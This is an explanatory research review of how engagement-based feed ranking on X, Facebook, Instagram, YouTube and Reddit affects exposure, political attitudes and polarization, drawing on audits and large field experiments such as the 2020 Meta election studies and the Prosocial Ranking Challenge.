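The bottom three rows of the table suggest how a feed might drift away from its user's values. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts to argue. If a Democrat replies angrily to a post about tradition, the ranker may predict more replies to similar posts and show her more of them. She then has more to argue with, and her new replies go into the next round of training data. Epstein and colleagues call this a flywheel.

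Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but with the revised 2023 weights and calibrated predictions, they would account for between half and two-thirds of the points from likes, reposts and replies. The share depends on how many of the other actions are reposts. X may have used different weights in autumn 2024.

There is much less evidence for the flywheel than for the mismatch. The engagement data cover 24 hours and contain 961 labelled actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the results for replies rest on about 65 of them, divided between two parties. The researchers also did not track whether anyone's feed changed after a reply. They say others must still test the mechanism causally and with more data.

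They also do not establish why Democrats fared worse. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein suggested that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The audit offers some support for an explanation based on content, because posts that were popular across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranker that favours popular posts could therefore produce a partisan gap even if both parties replied in the same way.

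X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the ranking no longer favoured replies in this way. According to 404 Media, he confirmed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. In July 2026 X had multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X did not have to improve its predictions to do this. Bier gave no data, so outsiders cannot tell how X measured the reduction or whether it lasted.

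Users could also rank feeds by their own values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues let people set a weight for each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched participants' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. But this approach has the same problem as relying on stated preferences. Epstein told 404 Media that he worried about "value echo chambers", where people see only what fits the values they already have. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) mentions another option, promoting posts that express values opposed groups share.

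### From exposure to belief

Both audits measured what users were shown and how far it differed from what they want or value. Neither can show that a feed changed anyone's beliefs, let alone a society. Milli and colleagues came closest by asking readers how each tweet made them feel about their opponents, but an immediate reaction to one tweet may fade within the hour. Large changes in exposure can also leave beliefs unchanged. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for three months without measurably changing beliefs or polarization.

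An audit's result also depends on its baseline. A chronological feed is an obvious choice because platforms often offer one, but it favours accounts that post often, and not everyone prefers it. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a survey in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

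The chronological baseline also reflects past rankings, because people discover accounts through the ranked feed and then follow them. If authors have also learned to write what the ranking rewards, their posts appear in both feeds, so comparing the feeds doesn't detect that change. As Milli and colleagues point out, the ranking's long-term effect on content could therefore be larger than the one they measured. To find out, researchers need to know how authors respond when a ranking changes.

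### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case began in January 2018, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being. Facebook also had a commercial motive. Metz, citing internal documents, reported for CNN that comments, likes and reshares had been falling in 2017 and that the company wanted to act quickly.

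In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), using documents leaked to the Wall Street Journal. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

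The points did not depend on whether a comment was friendly. A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed about things that white people are "guilty of saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or other commenters. If every share had no text and every comment counted as significant, the post would have earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes. Comments would have accounted for 88% of those points.

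The change largely achieved its aims. Internal tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, although they spent less time there. Posts shared by close contacts were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook's researchers also found that false, toxic and violent content was unusually common among reshares, which the new formula weighted heavily.

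The documents describe how some publishers and parties responded. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook in autumn 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed this to the new ranking. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

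Facebook's staff proposed changes to individual parts of the formula. One part raised a post's rank if Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this part reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made this change for posts about civic matters and health. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook had also cut the value of the angry emoji, which started at 5 points, to zero by October 2020, according to a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021).

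### Did parties really change what they posted?

The documents are good evidence that parties and publishers complained and that Facebook's staff took the complaints seriously, but weaker evidence that the ranking changed what parties posted. The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians may like to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Publishers had their own grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018.

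An outside analysis by Sotrender, a Polish analytics firm, only partly confirms the politicians' account. Sotrender examined the major parties' public posts for the Washington Post and found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well earlier. But the opposition party Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, well before the change in ranking. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. As Stars and Stripes notes, the analysis covered only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere. The incentive seems to have moved in the direction politicians described, but the parties did not respond uniformly.

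Other evidence has a similar weakness. Nieman Lab (2019) reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on abortion, religion and guns were prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. It cautioned that such content might have become more common without the change. In Spain, insults and threats on political Facebook pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence.

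Comparing platforms helps rule out events that affect both. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) describes a study of the Facebook and Twitter pages of local American political parties from 2016 to 2021. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen on Facebook but not on Twitter. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to those of Democratic posts, although Democrats posted more often.

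A national shift in political mood should have shown up on Twitter too, so something specific to Facebook is a plausible cause. But the increase came months after the algorithm change was announced, and the researchers could not see the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the change was an implausible explanation because it had reduced the amount of public content, including posts by parties. The study measured reactions to posts, so it also does not show whether parties changed what they wrote.

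### Ranking as a selection environment

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers should treat engagement ranking as a selection environment for messages. Ranking gives some messages more exposure, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. In his view, this is how mixed findings on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the information a society shares.

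Research on habits supports the learning step. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews evidence that users quickly learn which posts earn likes, and that sharing attention-grabbing content can become a habit even when the content is inaccurate. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio) models a related loop, in which users' behaviour and what a ranking makes visible affect each other. In the model, giving likes and reshares more weight in the ranking amplifies misinformation.

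An audit could miss this process, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 20% of posts are hostile, and the ranking gives a hostile post 20% more exposure than a calm one. Each month, authors write the two kinds in proportion to the total exposure each kind received the month before. The ratio of hostile to calm posts then grows by 20% a month, and after ten months 61% of posts are hostile.

| | Hostile posts in the chronological feed | Hostile posts in the ranked feed | Gap |
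|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20% | 23% | 3 points |
| After ten months | 61% | 65% | 4 points |

Audits at the beginning and end would measure almost the same gap between the two feeds, even though the share of hostile posts has tripled. The calculation assumes that every author cares only about exposure. If such authors write a tenth of all posts and the others never change their behavior, the hostile share rises only from 20% to 24%.

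A feed can also select for a style without any author learning to use it, if those who already write that way gain an audience and others lose theirs. Poland's far-right Confederation party, founded in late 2018, may be an example. Its social media chief told the Washington Post that the party was good at emotional messages, and he credited Facebook with about 70% of its success. The party won 7% of the vote in 2019 and had the largest Facebook following of any Polish party by 2021. Its unusually young supporters may also explain its reach. Stars and Stripes reports that cutting the weight of the angry emoji made little difference to the party.

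Clementson's argument explains how ranking could have small effects on readers but a large effect on supply. However, the effects on readers would also be small if ranking hardly mattered. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to measure supply itself, for example by following the same authors on several platforms before and after one platform changes its ranking. The Polish data come close to this for a few parties, but the results are mixed.

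## Feed experiments that found no change in political attitudes

Researchers can test how ranking affects users by changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group and surveying all participants afterwards. The largest such tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers greatly changed what people saw, sometimes for the worse, but detected no change in polarization.

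Seventeen academics ran the project with researchers at Meta. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics chose the questions and had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Invitations to take part appeared at the top of people's feeds. Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that the study was advertised to 14.6 million Facebook users and that 193,880 of them (about 1.3%) agreed.

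Each of the three feed experiments on Facebook had about 23,000 participants. The changes lasted from 24 September to 23 December. Participants answered two surveys before the changes began and up to three during that period, including two after the election.

### Newest posts first

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others with the default ranking. The sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

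Participants who kept the default ranking spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American who used it at least monthly. Those given the chronological feed spent 37% more, so it cut their time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). They also reacted to fewer posts and moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube.

On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of uncivil posts, initially 3.2%, by 43%. But it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, initially 2.6%, by 69%. People also spent less time scrolling, so the number of posts they saw from these sources probably rose by less, about a third if views fell in proportion to time spent. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22% and incivility did not fall.

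Guess and his co-authors had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization and make people less informed about the campaign. But the surveys showed no significant difference in affective polarization, disagreement over policy, political knowledge or whether people said they had voted.

### No reshared posts

Facebook's own researchers had found that false and toxic content was unusually common among reshares. A second experiment led by Guess, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed every reshared post from some users' feeds. Political news in those feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 31%. The users' time on Facebook fell by about 5%.

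Polarization again did not change significantly, but participants became worse at recognizing real events from the past week's news. Guess explained in an interview, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), that most of the political news people see on Facebook reaches them through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares therefore left people less informed on balance. The loss of knowledge is clear among the participants, but less certain for Facebook users in general. This is a small example of a correction that reduced untrustworthy content, as intended, but worsened an outcome people care about more.

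### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular idea that social media polarizes people by showing them mostly content from their own side. A Facebook classifier estimated the political leaning of 23,377 participants and of their friends, groups and pages. For half of the participants, Facebook then demoted everything from sources that shared their leaning, including posts unrelated to politics. The researchers used the strongest demotion that did not leave some feeds nearly empty.

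On a typical day, the control group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources. The treated group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side replaced only some of the missing like-minded posts, rising from about 55 a day to 71, and posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced most of the others. The feed also became slightly more civil. Time on Facebook did not change significantly, but people became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

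Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. None changed significantly. They also made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies or little political knowledge, and found no significant effects.

| Facebook experiment | Usual ranking | Newest first | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
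|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | | Down 21% | Down 5% | No significant change |
| Share of posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of posts from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | | Up 69% | Down 31% | Down 28% |
| Affective polarization | | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

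The 28% figure covers only sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

### How small an effect the experiments could detect

Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight main measures. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25 points, that is a change of 3 points. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, or less than one point on that scale. The eighth estimate, for whether people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD and less precise.

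The precision comes partly from the size of the sample. With two groups of about 11,700 people, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(1/11,700 + 1/11,700), or 0.013 SD, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.026 SD. The researchers also knew how each person had answered before the experiment. If earlier answers account for three-quarters of the variance in later ones, adjusting for them leaves only a quarter of the variance and halves the interval. A study that precise would usually detect an effect of 0.018 SD, close to the detectable effect of 0.019 SD that Nyhan and colleagues report for affective polarization within their sample. Weighting the sample to resemble all Facebook users makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

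Cunningham, an economist who formerly worked at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect on affective polarization below 0.03 SD in all three experiments in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* He complains that most of the debate has been about whether the changes "have an effect", when the useful question is how large an effect the data allow.

### Leaving the platform altogether

The same project tested a much larger change. According to Prithvi Iyer, a team led by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election.

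Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.062. The estimate for Instagram was nearly the same. Neither was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news (by 0.098 SD) and were possibly a little better at telling true claims from false ones. Their emotional state improved by 0.060 SD.

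These estimates lean toward Facebook being slightly polarizing, so "no effect" would be too strong a summary. But if losing the whole platform changes polarization by at most 0.06 SD, reordering its posts for a few weeks would probably change it less, unless the platform has some depolarizing influence that hides a harmful effect of ranking.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment, in which researchers removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the same six weeks. Among 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, they detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

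### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

The Facebook experiments mostly removed things that critics blame for polarization. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested the effect of making recommendations more one-sided. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 people across four studies.

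In the first three studies, participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch an opening video. They then chose up to four more videos, each time from a list of four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video the person had just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants took a second survey right afterward. The main outcome was an index of views on the policy, from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

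The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 12 percentage points among conservatives and 6 among liberals. They also lengthened the sessions of moderates who had started with a liberal video by 7.3 minutes in one study, and shortened the sessions of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 4.9 minutes in another.

Views on the policies hardly changed, although the studies could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on the index. The two exceptions were in the third study, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

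The difference in what people watched was modest, however. Suppose someone picks at random from the slanted lists, starting from a video on her own side. Her first choice has a 75% chance of being on that side too. But if she picks the opposing video, the next list slants the other way, so the chance falls to 62.5% for her second choice, 56.3% for the third and 53.1% for the fourth. The average is 62%, compared with 50% for balanced lists, so over four choices she watches about half a video more from her own side. One would expect this to have only a small effect on attitudes, and finding a small effect provides little evidence about a feed that stays on one side whatever the user picks.

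The surveys could detect persuasion when it was stronger. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those randomly assigned a conservative opening video ended up slightly more conservative than those assigned a liberal one. In the fourth study, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Whether the videos became more extreme or stayed equally extreme made no detectable difference to participants' attitudes, but which side the videos took did affect moderates' attitudes.

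Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also kept the set of videos largely fixed, so the experiment could not show whether recommendations influence what creators make.

### Facebook's emergency changes

The election study compared Facebook's default feed with an alternative, but Facebook changed the default feed while the study was under way. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Participants with the default feed therefore did not have Facebook's normal ranking, and Guess and colleagues had not reported this.

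Bagchi and colleagues used separate data on views of news links to estimate that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that readers may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

In the experiment, the default ranking showed about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the same amount of content from a chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the default feed's number by 24%, a rough calculation puts the number under the normal ranking at about 78 (59/0.76). The default feed would then have shown 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, rather than 41% fewer.

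This assumes that the changes caused the whole drop, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect chronological feeds. Bagchi and colleagues measured a drop that began on 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment, and they defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues. However, they note that false claims about the election may have surged at the time, in which case the effect of the changes was larger than the 24% drop.

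Guess and his co-authors replied that the emergency changes limit how far their results generalize but do not invalidate them. The comparison is valid for the weeks of the experiment, because Facebook assigned people to the two feeds at random and both groups used them at the same time. But if the normal ranking polarizes people and the emergency version did not, moving people from the emergency version to a chronological feed would have no effect on polarization, which is what the experiment found. The null result therefore applies to the ranking Facebook ran in late 2020, which was probably more cautious than usual.

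Evidence from the project suggests that the emergency measures had a large effect. Prithvi Iyer describes a later paper by the same collaboration, which found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time Facebook was introducing the measures. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of industry control over such research, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures. Preregistering analyses does not protect academics against this kind of undisclosed change, because platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could improve its ranking while the study runs.

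### The case that feed effects are small

Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the first results added to research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause affective polarization or meaningfully change political attitudes. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* quotes him as conceding that such questions are "not fully settled".

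Meta had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Michael Wagner, a social scientist whom the project asked to observe its work, said in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Their push may have affected the headlines, but it would not have changed the estimates. Wagner also judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy.

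One reason to accept the results is that the experiments changed feeds in opposite directions. People with the chronological feed saw much more untrustworthy content and people without reshares saw much less, yet polarization stayed about the same in both groups. Posts from the opposing political side became rarer in two of the experiments and more common in the third, again without a detectable effect. If these kinds of exposure strongly influenced attitudes within three months, at least one experiment should have shown it.

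The effects may have been small partly because few of the posts participants saw were political. Political posts made up 13.5% of what they saw on Facebook. If the same was true of the 51 like-minded posts a day that Nyhan and colleagues removed, only about seven of them were political. People also hear about politics from friends, colleagues and television. Guess told Grossmann that television seems to have somewhat stronger political effects than social media, and that Americans spend far more time watching it. Researchers have also found it hard to change anyone's mind by any means during a presidential campaign.

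Cunningham concludes from evidence outside the experiments that social media probably does not account for most of the increase in polarization in the United States. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Other countries have social media too but do not show a similar rise.

These results are a problem for anyone trying to predict a societal outcome from measurements of a feed. A forecaster who knew only that incivility had fallen by 43%, or that untrustworthy content had risen by 69%, would have done best to ignore the figure and predict no change in polarization.

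### What the researchers say they did not show

Nyhan drew a narrower lesson than Clegg did. According to Just Security's *The Meta Studies*, he said the findings suggest certain remedies may be less promising than some people hoped. A remedy can fail even if it removes a real cause of the problem, because removing a cause does not always undo its effects. Many participants had used Facebook for years by 2020, and the experiments could not measure how those years had already affected them. Nyhan and colleagues did check whether newer users responded differently, and found no evidence that they did.

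Small effects over three months could also add up. Cunningham estimates that affective polarization in the United States has risen by 1.1 SD over 40 years, and that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments measured, because social media has lasted longer than the experiments and has also reached people's friends and families. Twenty times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD, a little over half of the rise. He also says the experiments are consistent with social media having caused the whole rise, but that would take a factor of about 37. The multipliers are his rough estimates, and nobody has measured them.

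A null result can also occur when effects cancel out. The chronological feed reduced incivility, which might make people less hostile, but increased political and untrustworthy content, which might make them more hostile. Guess told Grossmann that many things changed at once and that their net effect was hard to predict. The experiment shows that the changes had little effect together, which does not rule out harm from any one of them alone.

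The choice of survey questions matters too. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder (2023) argue that people's settled attitudes rarely respond to a short change in a product. Iyer, who worked on Facebook's effects on society for more than four years, and Schroeder cite an internal Facebook study, with a larger sample, in which big changes to the ranking had no measurable effect on users' well-being either. Its researchers recommended asking about specific experiences instead, such as whether people had recently seen something upsetting. Such questions would be more sensitive to changes in the feed, but they measure people's experience of using it, not whether the feed changes a society.

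The results may also be out of date. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger admires the experiments but doubts that anyone can apply them to today's platforms, because Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021 and nobody can rerun the study on the old one. He also quotes the researchers as saying they could not address "general equilibrium" effects, which appear only when everyone's feed changes, including the feeds of a participant's friends.

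Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources because they thought increasing it would be unethical. They warn that increasing exposure could polarize people even though reducing it does not depolarize them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry on X, where switching the ranking algorithm on shifted users' political attitudes but switching it off did not.

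## Experiments that changed attitudes, perceptions or behaviour

Four field experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found that changing a feed can change what people think about politics or about one another. None needed a platform's cooperation. The researchers paid people to change a setting, rearranged posts with a browser extension or built their own feeds, and surveyed the participants afterward. Most of the effects were small, and several were on outcomes that nobody had designed the ranking to influence.

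### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X's users could choose between a chronological feed and the ranked "For You" feed, which was the default. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users that summer and asked which feed they used. They then paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 had used the ranked feed beforehand and 1,206 (24%) the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch, so the study tested the effects of both turning the ranking on and turning it off.

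| Effect compared with people who kept their feed, in SD | Gaining the ranking | Losing the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **0.11** | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | **0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **0.12** | 0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and news | **0.12** | 0.02 |
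| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Bold type marks effects that are significant at the 5% level. Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 41% expressed anti-Zelensky views, compared with 20% and 33% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

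Among people who lost the ranking, the index of all opinions rose by 0.02 SD (the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06). It would have fallen by 0.12 SD if losing the ranking had reversed the effect of gaining it. A lack of data cannot explain the difference, because this half of the study had three times as many people as the other.

Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such feelings are less likely than opinions on current events to change within a few weeks.

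X's ranker did well on engagement, its own standard. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and people who were switched to the ranked feed became more engaged. But this success did not predict the political effect, because a like counts the same whatever the politics of the post. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effect is specific to the platform and the period, and depends on the preferences of the platform's owner, among other things.

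The February 2023 audit of Twitter would also have been a poor basis for predicting the ranking's effect on affective polarization. It found that the ranking amplified hostility toward political opponents, yet a few months later the ranking made no measurable difference to affective polarization.

### Why losing the ranking changed nothing

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred of the participants. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. The ranked feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and of conservative posts (17% versus 15%). Liberal posts made up about a third of both feeds.

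People who were switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than people who stayed with the chronological feed. The increase was largest for conservative activists. They did not follow significantly more liberal accounts or news outlets. People who were switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the same kinds of accounts.

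Gauthier and colleagues calculated how this changes a chronological feed. Among people who had gained the ranking, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%. If one of these users switched the ranking off again, about 24% of the posts in their feed would still come from conservative accounts. Most people in the other half of the study had probably found some of the accounts they followed through the ranking long before the experiment began, so it had already shaped the feed they saw after switching it off.

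Engineers often test whether a component matters by removing it and seeing what changes. This test can miss an effect that persists through choices users made while the component was active. This persistence could explain why replacing Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes.

The main objection to this account is that the two groups in the study were different kinds of people. Users had to choose the chronological feed actively, and the 24% who had done so were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues assigned feeds at random within this group, so the effect on its members is causal. But the other 76% might not have reacted to the ranking in the same way, even when it was new to them.

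Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen, and the effects did not vary with the prediction. Neither check covers traits that the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control, and they acknowledge that such traits may contribute to the asymmetry.

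The data on followed accounts do not show which explanation is right, because people who choose their own feed may also be quicker to follow someone new. An experiment that switched the ranking on and then off again for the same people would separate the two.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Turning on X's ranking changes many things at once. For example, it raises the share of posts from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%, which might offset the effect of any additional hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, kept X's ranking and changed only the position of posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or animosity toward the other party. For ten days, their browser extension identified these posts and moved them up in some participants' feeds and down in others', while leaving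 the feeds of control groups in their original order.

People who saw more of these posts felt colder toward the other party, and people who saw fewer felt warmer, in both cases by slightly more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. These shifts appeared both in short surveys inside the feed and in a survey after the experiment, and were about the same for both parties' supporters. The reranking also affected the emotions participants reported while using the feed, but not those they reported in the later survey.

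In this experiment, a component's target did predict the outcome. A classifier detected partisan hostility, the extension changed how much of it people saw, and their own hostility changed in the same direction. More exposure raised hostility about as much as less exposure lowered it, whereas switching X's ranking on and off had asymmetric effects. One possible reason is that the extension acted on the posts directly, so hostile posts stayed in their new positions regardless of which accounts users had followed earlier.

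The result may differ from the null result for Facebook's chronological feed because uncivil posts were so rare on Facebook that the chronological feed reduced their share by only about 1.4 percentage points. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were also political, more than three times the share in the Facebook experiments, so a classifier for political hostility can affect more of the feed on X.

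Ten days is too short to show whether a 2-point shift would grow, hold steady or fade as people got used to the new feed. A longer experiment with similar rankers offers some evidence on this.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The 9,386 participants installed an extension that sent a batch of posts to the researchers' server and displayed whatever the server returned. The control group's posts also went through the server but kept their original order, so that every participant experienced the same delay.

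The researchers chose the first two of these rankers themselves and selected the others through a competition:

- *Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by their average score for six qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* does the same but subtracts points for insults, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar features.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that go against party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
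- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicts both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

The second ranker scores each post as B − ½P − ½T, where B is the average score for the constructive qualities, P covers manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T covers toxicity. Suppose a well-argued but angry post scores 0.6 on B, 0.4 on P and 0.2 on T, while a gentle personal story scores 0.5 on B and zero on the others. *Uprank Bridging* puts the angry post first, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the second ranker puts the story first, by 0.5 to 0.3, because it subtracts points for manipulative rhetoric and toxicity.

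The classifiers that produced these scores came from Google's Jigsaw unit, which also helped fund the study. One of them was meant to detect nuance. It scored 0.88 on a standard measure of accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, but Stray and colleagues dropped it because in practice it mostly detected long comments.

The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. The first three columns are in SD and the last three are in minutes per day. Bold again marks significance at the 5% level.

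| Ranker | Affective polarization | Reported experience | News knowledge | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | 0.041 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | −0.028 | **−0.37** | **0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | −0.019 | **−0.46** | **0.36** | −0.14 |
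| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | 0.06 | **−0.51** | 0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.089 | **−0.38** | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.024 | **−0.37** | **0.32** | **−0.20** |

Together the rankers reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.05. This effect is small enough to be compatible with the null results on Facebook. The gap in warmth narrowed by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, but this change is significant only at the 10% level.

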